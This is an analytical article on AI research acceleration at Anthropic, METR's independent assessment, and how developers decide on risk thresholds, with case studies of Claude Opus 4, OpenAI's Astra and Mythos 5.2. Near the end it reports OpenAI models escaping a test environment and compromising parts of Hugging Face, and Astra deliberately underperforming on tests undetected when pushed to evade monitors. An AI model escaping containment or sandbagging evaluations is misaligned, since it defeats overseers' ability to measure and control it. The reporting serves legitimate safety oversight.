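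METR's most important objection was that Anthropic had based its argument on whether a model could fully automate research, even though AI could speed up progress a great deal before then. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. METR's own tests indicated that the model could not do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it automating any of them. The lack of reports is weak evidence, since a company could automate its own research without telling anyone.

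### 1.97 and "less than a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. By then Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products and systems, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) says that Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence than before, because its best tests of individual tasks were saturated. Anthropic therefore had to rely more on signs that research as a whole was speeding up.

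Those signs pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2", according to Anthropic's public report, which Zinner (2026) quotes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Anthropic was less sure in the private version, which METR read. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

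The difference between 1.97 and 2 amounts to 11 days of normal progress over a year, far less than anyone can measure. The public wording was literally true, but most readers would have taken it to mean that Anthropic was well below its threshold.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a doubling of the rate of progress. These two judgements are compatible, because an early-warning threshold is supposed to be crossed while the risk is still low. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

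### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On the same day, METR published a study of the speed-up itself, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had a team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff working at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. A passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) adds measurements from the main stages of training and forecasts for a future model to that list. METR called the access unprecedented, but Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or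 unreleased models.

METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

The main measurement is the growth of AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the speed since October 2025 with the speed between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny gives these results:

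| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier speed |
|---|---|
| Growth in AECI, main analysis | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Growth in AECI under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2, but possibly nearer 1.3 or 3 |

At 1.9 times its earlier speed, Anthropic made as much progress in the latest year as it would previously have made in almost two. If we treat the confidence interval as a rough probability distribution, there is around a 40% chance that the true multiple is above two. This assumes that METR's main method is right, and under other methods the multiple could be as low as 1.1. No multiple in the table is close to the fivefold speed in OpenAI's threshold.

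In Mowshowitz's view, the scores of later, unreleased models rule out the possibility that Mythos Preview was a one-off jump after which the old pace resumed. He writes that someone could still argue this from the public models alone. The unreleased models' scores also raised the estimate from about 1.7, in the test report for one of Anthropic's Haiku models, to 1.9.

The fall to 1.4 when other companies' models are included is harder to interpret. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 overstates the acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make their scores a less reliable guide to ability than Anthropic's. A third possibility is that Anthropic was catching up with the rest of the industry, as some outside analysts had argued about Mythos Preview.

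### What else could have raised the scores

METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cites no decisive evidence for it.

The percentage matters because one of the baselines in Anthropic's policy is the pace to be expected without AI. If 80% of the extra speed comes from AI, then of the 0.9 added to the old pace, AI contributed 0.72 and other causes 0.18. Without AI, progress would have run at 1.18 times the old pace, so AI multiplied it by

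1.9 / 1.18 = 1.6

By these figures, AI alone had not yet doubled the pace of progress. Overall progress would have to reach about 2.7 times the old pace before an 80% share amounted to a doubling.

METR has to rule out other causes before it can attribute the acceleration to AI. The most obvious is more computing power, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. But developers also use chips to test ideas, and a company with more revenue can buy more chips and hire more people. Todd calculated in the spring that revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. METR looked at staff numbers, which would have helped it detect a hiring boom. Hiring enough people to double progress in a year would also be difficult, because new researchers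 need training and then compete for the same chips.

A company can also tune its models to the kinds of tasks in the benchmarks, which raises scores faster than ability. This can distort AECI more as its benchmarks saturate, because the few tasks still unsolved then determine much of the score. The best check is to give old and new models tests that no developer has seen. If the acceleration is smaller on those tests, some of it came from tuning.

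METR says its estimate might also be too high if the baseline period was unusually slow. This is a real concern, since Anthropic's scores rose only seven points in the roughly nine months before Claude Opus 4.5.

METR thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, and that AI is the main reason the faster pace has continued. Anthropic had said something similar in August about its own trend. If a company discovers a better training method that speeds up progress for six months, the pace should fall back once the company has used up the gains. If the pace stays high, something else must be sustaining it, and growing use of AI is a natural explanation. But this reasoning works only if someone can show that the first cause has faded, and *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons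 for attributing the continued pace to AI.

Anthropic could get better evidence by withholding its newest models from randomly chosen teams for a few weeks. The comparison would miss benefits that build up over months, and the teams would probably hate it, judging by the developers who refused to submit tasks they might have to do without AI. But it would directly test whether the models cause research to speed up, which another year of AECI scores cannot do.

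### From doubled progress to a tenfold speed-up of researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra estimates this speedup at about tenfold, using a three-step argument. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material.

The first separates algorithms from chips. Researchers who improve algorithms control only part of effective compute, because the rest comes from chips. When training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, doubling the rate of progress means an 81-fold gain instead of a ninefold one. If training compute still only triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. In general, algorithmic progress has to speed up by a factor of

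2 + c / a

where c and a are the normal growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, measured in logarithms. With equal rates the factor is 3, and if training compute grows half as fast as efficiency it is 2.5. Cotra puts the factor at 2.5 to 3, then widens it to 2 to 3 because she is unsure how large the overall acceleration is and how much of it comes from AI.

Next, she assumes that finding better algorithms takes labour and computing power for experiments in roughly equal measure:

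speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas model. If computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, doubling the speed of algorithmic progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Researchers therefore have to work four to nine times as fast.

Finally, the easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster. Before AI helped much, hiring and growth in computing power made up for discoveries getting harder. Now the difficulty rises faster but the human workforce does not grow any faster, so AI has to help more and more to sustain the doubled pace. For example, if a sixfold speed-up was enough at the start and the next discovery has since become two thirds harder than normal growth can offset, the speed-up now has to be tenfold. Cotra estimates that the required speed-up is about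 tenfold after several months of faster progress, but says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

A tenfold speed-up here means that every researcher does everything ten times as fast, including thinking and talking to colleagues. This is far more valuable than having ten times as many researchers, who would have to divide the work and coordinate. Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold. The agreement is encouraging, but such reports have often been inaccurate.

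The second assumption has the largest effect on the answer. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has suggested giving labour an exponent of 0.55 instead of 0.5. Anthropic's researchers would then have to work 7.4 times as fast to triple algorithmic progress, instead of nine times, which changes little. But if experiments are the main bottleneck and labour's exponent is only 0.3, they would have to work 39 times as fast. Hardly anyone believes they do, so someone who thinks experiments matter that much should doubt that AI caused the doubling.

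Cotra also assumes that AI accounts for nearly all of the acceleration. If the rise is 1.9-fold, AI accounts for 80% of it, and training compute and efficiency normally grow at the same rate, then AI has made algorithmic progress about 2.1 times as fast as it would otherwise be. That requires a speed-up of just over fourfold, before allowing for discoveries getting harder. The tenfold figure is therefore near the top of what METR's central estimates imply, unless discoveries have already become much harder.

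### What eight times as much code implies

In June, Anthropic said that its engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, and that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, as Fortune (2026) reported. Thomas Kwa of METR asked how much more research this output represents if AI helps only with coding. Some of his colleagues disagree with his analysis.

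Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code and half on everything else, such as planning experiments and reading results. In the Cobb-Douglas version of Kwa's model, the value of their work is the square root of code multiplied by other work. Eight times the code with the same amount of other work gives

√8 ≈ 2.8

so the researcher is 2.8 times as productive.

That version assumes a single value for how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, but nobody knows the true value. Kwa therefore varied this quantity, called the elasticity of substitution. The table shows his model's results for three values.

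| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up on coding itself | Share of time now spent coding | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (hard to replace) | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 (the example above) | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 (easy to replace) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 |

The overall result barely changes, because the eightfold rise in code limits which coding speed-ups are consistent with each assumption about how well code substitutes for planning. If extra code is of little use without more planning, researchers will shift their time to planning, so coding must have become extremely fast for them to still produce eight times as much code. If code is a good substitute for planning, they will spend most of their time coding, and a much smaller speed-up explains the same output. Anthropic could narrow the range further by publishing how its researchers divide their time.

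But lines of code are a poor measure of research. AI may write longer code to do the same thing. Data from only ten developers in METR's early-2025 trial suggest that it writes 1.83 times as much (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). Dividing eight by 1.83 gives 4.4 times as much useful code, which implies a speed-up of 2.1. Nate Rush, commenting on a draft, suggested that AI might write 1.5 times as much code for the same function, and that half of the code might have very little value. That would give 2.7 times as much useful code and a speed-up of 1.6. People also write code because doing so has become easy or enjoyable, whether or not it advances research. Kwa considers a speed-up below two unlikely and gives a central estimate of about 2.5.

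His estimate is much lower than Cotra's, but the two do not measure quite the same thing. Kwa used data from the second quarter of 2026 and assumed no help outside coding, while Cotra was working out what it would take to explain progress up to October. Putting Kwa's 2.8 through the first two steps of Cotra's argument in reverse makes the gap easier to see. Algorithmic progress would be √2.8, or about 1.7 times, its normal speed. If algorithms normally account for half of overall progress, the overall speed-up would be

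(1 + 1.7) / 2 ≈ 1.3

On these assumptions, AI coding agents alone therefore do not explain a 1.9-fold acceleration. AI may also have helped with the rest of the work, or it may have become much more useful between spring and October. If neither is true, a large part of the acceleration has some other cause.

### Whether the acceleration will compound

Faster research produces better AI, which could speed up research again. Cotra warns that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. At double speed, a normal year of progress takes six months. If each year's worth of progress doubles the speed again, the next takes three months, the one after that six weeks, and so on. These periods never add up to more than 12 months. Real research could not speed up forever, but even a few doublings would fit several years of progress into one.

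The forecast depends heavily on how much each round of progress adds to the speed. The first three normal years' worth of progress take ten and a half months if each year's worth doubles the speed, and about 15 months if each raises it by only 20%.

Whether the speed rises at all comes down to a race between better AI and harder discoveries. In Cotra's model, suppose a normal year of progress multiplies the researchers' speed-up by u, and makes discoveries harder by a factor of d after allowing for growth in staff and computing power. The speed of algorithmic progress changes by a factor of

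√u / d

In an invented example where discoveries become 1.5 times as hard, progress accelerates if AI triples the speed-up (a factor of 1.15) but slows if AI only doubles it (a factor of 0.94). A small difference between these two quantities, the speed-up and the difficulty, could therefore decide the outcome, and nobody outside Anthropic has good estimates of either.

Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. According to Bot Mutiny, AI systems could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, but researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that they might soon. Mowshowitz quotes Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data on automation, in which Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

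The best reason to doubt an explosion is that some of the work may stay slow. If AI did 90% of a researcher's work instantly but gave no help with the other 10%, the researcher would be ten times as fast and could get no faster. Cotra's tenfold estimate can therefore be right only if AI already speeds up nearly everything researchers do. Further gains would have to come from tasks that still need people, and in April Anthropic said the acceleration was concentrated in carrying out engineering work rather than in research judgement. However quickly someone designs an experiment, it also takes time to run on the chips.

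Recent forecasts were too low, which is a reason not to rely too much on such limits. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. He argues that people who were surprised by METR's result had underestimated the public evidence. His argument is partly hindsight, but the limits forecasters expected to slow progress in 2026 were at least weaker than they thought.

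### What Anthropic redacted

The agreement between Anthropic and METR allowed Anthropic to remove any non-public information from METR's text. METR could disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists intermediate measures of research progress, estimates of improvements in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the redacted evidence. The analysis of bottlenecks would have been the most useful for judging whether the acceleration will compound.

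Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is credible, because an account of which parts of model training AI has sped up, and by how much, would help competitors decide what to automate first, and faster competitors would leave less time for safety work. But Anthropic alone decided what counted as confidential, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Midway through the project, it also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on this, so there is no reason to think a bad result prompted the decision. METR adds that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies.

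Outsiders can be fairly confident that Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen faster since October 2025. For the cause of the acceleration and the outlook for the next year, they have to rely mainly on METR's judgement. How far that should move someone depends on how often METR would reach the same conclusion if it were wrong. Suppose an outsider starts with even odds that AI is the main cause, and thinks METR would say so 80% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were not. METR's report then raises the outsider's probability to

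0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3) = 73%

If the outsider thinks METR would say so half the time even if it were false, the probability is 62%. Seeing the evidence could move the figure much further in either direction. But full publication might not settle the question. METR says that much of the redacted material has several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to combine it.

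A second evaluator with the same access would help, particularly if it reached its own view before reading METR's. Mowshowitz prefers the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let lawmakers see the complete report without giving it to competitors.

### Three versions of a securities filing

Before a company sells shares to the American public, it has to describe the risks to its business in a registration statement. Zinner compares Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, with the amendments of 2 and 10 November. In the first version, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. In the 2 November amendment, it added that this had already happened.

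In the amendment of 2 November, Anthropic also said that it "may imminently meet" its threshold, although it had not designated any current model as exceeding it. Cotra thought this too cautious because, on her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, the company had already crossed the threshold. METR's central estimate of about two supports her view, as does the fact that the policy does not require AI to have caused the whole acceleration. However, 1.9 is slightly below two, and AI's own contribution may have been closer to 1.6.

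On 10 November, Anthropic said it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold" and removed the sentence about current models. It based the determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because the threshold applies when Anthropic either observes or expects a doubling. In the test report for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic had said it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. He found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

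Acting on an expectation makes sense for an early warning. Anthropic acknowledges in the filing that much of its evidence comes from "lagging indicators". Benchmark scores reflect research already done, so it takes a year of scores to confirm a year of doubled progress. If research had doubled in speed in January, a company that waited for a full year's results would learn of it the following January, after two years' worth of progress at the normal rate had already happened.

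The drawback is that outsiders have much less to check. METR examined the data behind Anthropic's August estimate and found the factor of 1.97, but Anthropic redacted the forecasts for future models from METR's assessment. As Zinner notes, the filing also gives no date or estimated size for the expected acceleration and no indication of which models would produce it. Anthropic could have published a predicted AECI score for a particular date, which would have revealed little about its methods and let anyone check the forecast later.

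## Deciding when the threshold cannot be ruled out

Developers often have to decide what to do before they know whether a model has crossed a threshold, because their tests neither show that it has nor give good grounds for thinking it hasn't. For example, researchers at METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine the evidence on how far AI had sped up Anthropic's research.

### Who has to prove what

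To rule a crossing in or out, an assessor must show, with stated confidence, that a model is above or below the threshold. An assessor who requires 95% confidence for either conclusion, and who thinks there is a 30% chance that the model has crossed, can reach neither.

When a developer cannot rule out that its model has crossed the threshold, what happens next depends on its default rule. If it strengthens its protections only after someone shows that the model has crossed, a lack of evidence of danger is enough for work to continue as before, and anyone who is worried has to supply the proof. If it strengthens them unless it can rule out a crossing, the developer has to supply the proof, and a lack of evidence of danger is not enough.

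Anthropic adopted the second rule in its May 2025 policy. If it could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would "act as though the model has surpassed" it. To show this, Anthropic had to map the most likely routes to harm and test the model for the skills they require. It also had to show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not get useful results from a version of the model without safety training. Anthropic warned that there might be a long period when it could neither show that a model was close to a threshold nor rule out the risk.

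It makes sense for the developer to bear the burden of showing that the threshold has not been crossed, since it has the model, the staff and most of the evidence. But no developer could show this with certainty. As Barnett and Thiergart argued, tests set a lower bound on capability, not an upper one, so some chance of a crossing always remains. The developer therefore has to decide how large a chance it will accept.

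### How likely a crossing has to be

Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold. If the developer acts and the model has not crossed, it pays the cost of acting early, E, for protections it didn't need yet. If it does nothing and the model has crossed, the cost of acting late is Λ. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × E, and waiting has an expected cost of p × Λ. Acting is cheaper when

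p × Λ > (1 − p) × E

which rearranges to

p > E / (E + Λ)

With losses of 1 and 20, the developer should act once p exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. The table shows the cutoff for other losses.

| Cost of acting early | Cost of acting late | Act when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 20 | 4.8% |
| 5 | 20 | 20% |
| 1 | 100 | 1% |
| 19 | 1 | 95% |

Someone who waits to act until they are 95% confident that the threshold has been crossed is in effect treating a false alarm as 19 times as bad as a missed crossing, and few people would defend that ratio when the risk is a biological weapon.

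The rule also shows how good a test has to be before a pass counts for much. Suppose an assessor starts with a 20% probability that a model has crossed, and the test never gives a false alarm. If the test catches 90% of crossings and the model passes, the probability falls to

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 2.4%

and the developer can carry on. If the test catches only 60%, the probability after a pass is 9.1%, and with costs of 1 and 20 the developer should still act.

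### Why people dispute both costs

Acting early can mean losing revenue and waiting longer for medical and scientific advances. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), gives those advances as one reason not to stop AI development. The bigger dispute is about competitors. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause in some circumstances in February, arguing that the world is less safe if one company stops while its rivals race.

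If that is right, a pause reduces safety as well as costing money. A reader replying to StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) illustrates the argument with rough odds. If AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds it quickly, and a 60% chance when anyone else does, then Anthropic would lower the chance of a good outcome by stopping alone.

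This argument is much weaker for filters and better security, which reduce a company's lead only slightly. Every leading company can also make the same argument about its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma and quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that developers may have to slow down to give society time to adapt. Each company would lose much less ground if all of them slowed down together than if it paused alone.

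The expected harm from acting late, after crossing the threshold unprotected, is even harder to estimate. It is smaller than the harm from a catastrophe because a crossing might not cause one. If a catastrophe would do 2,000 units of harm and has a 1% chance of following a crossing, the expected harm is 20 units. Estimates of that chance easily differ by a factor of 100. At 0.1%, the expected harm is 2 units and the developer can wait until p reaches 33%, but at 10% it is 200 units and the developer should act when p reaches 0.5%.

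The developer would also suffer only part of the harm from acting late, since most of the victims would be outside the company. If society would lose 20 units but the company only 2, a self-interested company would wait until the probability reached one in three, whereas society would want it to act at one in 21. This is a strong reason for someone outside the company to set the ratio.

A developer can also choose among responses that are more or less disruptive. If responding too late would mean a loss of 20, extra monitoring that would mean a loss of 0.5 if unnecessary is worthwhile when the probability of a crossing is above 2.4%, but a pause that would mean a loss of 10 if unnecessary is not worthwhile until the probability reaches 33%. A developer could therefore reasonably keep working while saying that it cannot rule out a crossing, as long as it has taken the less disruptive precautions.

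### Safety margins

Protections take time to build, so the developer has to start before p reaches the limit. In the earlier invented example, the best guess for the threshold was a score of 188, with a standard deviation of 7, and scores rose by 14 points a year. To keep the chance of an unprotected crossing below about 5%, the protections have to be working by the time the best score reaches 176. If they take nine months to build, work has to start at about 166. If the developer tests only every four months, the early-warning threshold has to be about 161. That is 27 points below the best guess for the threshold, or nearly two years of progress.

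Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, stated its margin in effective compute. It committed Anthropic to test after every fourfold increase and at least every three months, with tests designed to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase short of the danger. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the three-month interval to six months. The May 2025 version kept that interval and let a senior officer order smaller steps between tests when a model was only just below a threshold.

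If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a sixfold margin lasts just under ten months. With a test every three months, the developer has at least six and a half months left when it gets the warning. If progress doubles in speed, the same margin lasts just under five months, and the developer may have less than two left after the warning. Tying the tests to effective compute helps a little, because they become more frequent as progress speeds up, but the margin still lasts less time. Anthropic also called measuring effective compute an open research question. It kept the calendar rule because it had no measure of improvements made after pretraining, such as better prompting and tools.

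Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, which the company can adjust if progress speeds up, serve the same purpose.

### Tests that are too rare or too weak

A margin only works if the tests detect when an AI model enters it. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models how late that detection might be. It puts danger on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5. Evaluators run tests aimed at different levels and take the highest level detected as their estimate. Tests aimed above the AI model's true level find nothing, and those at or below it sometimes miss, so the estimate is never too high and usually too low.

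Let k be the sensitivity of the tests, meaning the rate at which they detect danger per unit of the scale. Once the true danger is x units beyond the threshold, the chance that the evaluators have noticed is

1 − e^(−kx)

and the estimate trails the truth by about 1/k. Bova and colleagues compare two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other. Values of 2 and 0.5 for k reproduce their results.

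| | Sensitive tests (k = 2) | Weak tests (k = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical gap between real and estimated danger | 0.5 units | 2 units |
| Chance of having noticed 1 unit past the threshold | 86% | 39% |
| Chance of having noticed 2 units past the threshold | 98% | 63% |
| Average delay, if danger rises 1 unit per period | 0.5 periods | 1.5 periods |

The average delay for the weak tests leaves out the nearly 10% of cases in which they never detect the crossing at all.

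The results get much worse if evaluators run out of hard tests. When sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, the weaker tests miss the crossing altogether 40% of the time, compared with about 10% for the stronger ones. If the threshold is above level 6, both sets miss it more than 80% of the time. METR was in a similar position in the spring, when Claude Mythos Preview could do most of METR's longest tasks.

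Rare testing adds a further delay. Suppose danger rises by one unit a month and the developer tests every T months. On average, the model crosses halfway between two tests, so the average delay becomes

T/2 + 1/k

months. With a test every four months, this is 2.5 months for the sensitive tests and four for the weak ones. When Anthropic moved from three months to six, it explained that quarterly testing had left its teams too little time to improve the tests. In this model, the longer interval adds a month and a half, which is exactly what the developer would save by making the weak tests four times as sensitive. The change would have been worthwhile only if the tests became much better.

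Bova and colleagues acknowledge that k is hard to estimate for real tests, and they assume that tests never give false alarms. They also list ways people waste a good warning. For example, a company under a tight deadline may dismiss the first alarming result as a mistake and spend its remaining time justifying the dismissal.

### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections, although it had not established that the model needed them. The threshold for these protections was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) describes uplift trials, attempts by experts to draw out dangerous help, and tests of practical virology and of evading DNA screening. After these tests, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed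 the threshold. Its policy then required safeguards that could withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and security that could stop criminals and terrorists from stealing the model's weights. Anthropic expected to need 5% to 10% of its employees to meet that security standard.

The precaution may have been early, since the small laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit to beginners from AI models of that period. But Anthropic would have needed the protections within about a year anyway, because by June 2026 it was treating its newest model as able to help people make known weapons. While capability keeps rising, acting on a false alarm mostly means adding protections some months too soon, which is much less wasteful than adding protections that nobody ever needs.

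### Astra

OpenAI had less time to consider its evidence. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, which was still in development, had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had come to this conclusion the night before, after a few days of striking test results. A model can meet that threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws on its own, or by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

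OpenAI had not shown that Astra could do either, but it paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions wherever it worked as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

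The Astra warning does not account for OpenAI's whole slowdown, because a security incident also contributed. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company disclosed in July that other OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI later linked this pause to the Hugging Face incident. Its largest planned run was also still on hold on 18 August, and OpenAI restarted it on 28 August after putting new security requirements in place.

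By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra was Critical. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures the ability to turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 flaws that had become public between June and August. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In sessions led by experts, it broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI released the model on 3 September.

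The warning was therefore correct, and it came 25 days before the final classification. If OpenAI had waited for proof, it would have spent up to 25 more days training and testing a Critical model under weaker controls. One correct warning doesn't prove that the company's standard for warnings is right, but it shows that a developer can act on "cannot rule out" without abandoning a product.

The safety of the release is a separate question. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI relies on further filters and monitoring to catch the rest. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that when evaluators pushed Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected. Astra was following instructions when it hid its ability, and it broke security rules less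 often than GPT-5.6 Sol. But if a later model hid its ability without being told to, a low score would no longer rule out that it had crossed a threshold.

### Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic has judged three Mythos models in a row to be below its higher biological threshold, the ability to replace a scarce specialist in making a novel weapon. In June it called its verdict on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In September it reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". It did so again for Mythos 5.2, which it released on 9 November.

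These are best guesses that the models are below the threshold, and they don't rule out a crossing. "Some uncertainty" could mean a 10% chance that the model has crossed or a 40% chance, and if missing a crossing is 20 times as bad as acting needlessly, the developer should act in both cases. Anthropic does take precautions. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two names refer to the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cyber safeguards, but organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. A wrong verdict would therefore matter most if someone got round the safeguards, slipped through the vetting or stole the weights.

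The test results that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* are mixed. Teams used Mythos 5.2 on demanding scientific problems, one involving viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. But no team using any model has scored above three out of ten for feasibility. Mythos 5.2 also overestimated how novel its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered.

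Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is probably below the threshold. But he objects that Anthropic has not said what score would have put the model above it, and he is not convinced that the method would catch a sudden jump in advance. He expects that somebody will eventually find a way around the models' current failings.

The doubt is well founded because Anthropic's verdict depends so heavily on those failings. If poor judgement is the main thing holding the model back, better software around it or a human expert who checks its choices could remove that obstacle between two rounds of testing. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, found that most of the case rested on tests that people had to run. The newest automated test it knew of for this threshold was from May. Tests with human experts are probably the most realistic available, but they are slow and expensive, so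 Anthropic cannot repeat them after every improvement in tools. In terms of the Bova model, T is long even if k is high.

### Whether a warning buys enough time

A warning helps only if the developer can use the time it gains. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). The delay is at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

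Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. This figure is the median from a model by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works, and he thinks it is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. When pretraining starts in January, Anthropic can use everything its researchers have learned in the meantime and so make up most of the lost time.

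Amodei has also promised that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving AI, and he proposes a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate the effect of such waits in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Measure | Lifland's estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities | None |
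| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work | 37 days for superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months for AI research, 3.5–5 months for white-collar work | 126 days for superintelligence, with a 60-day wait |

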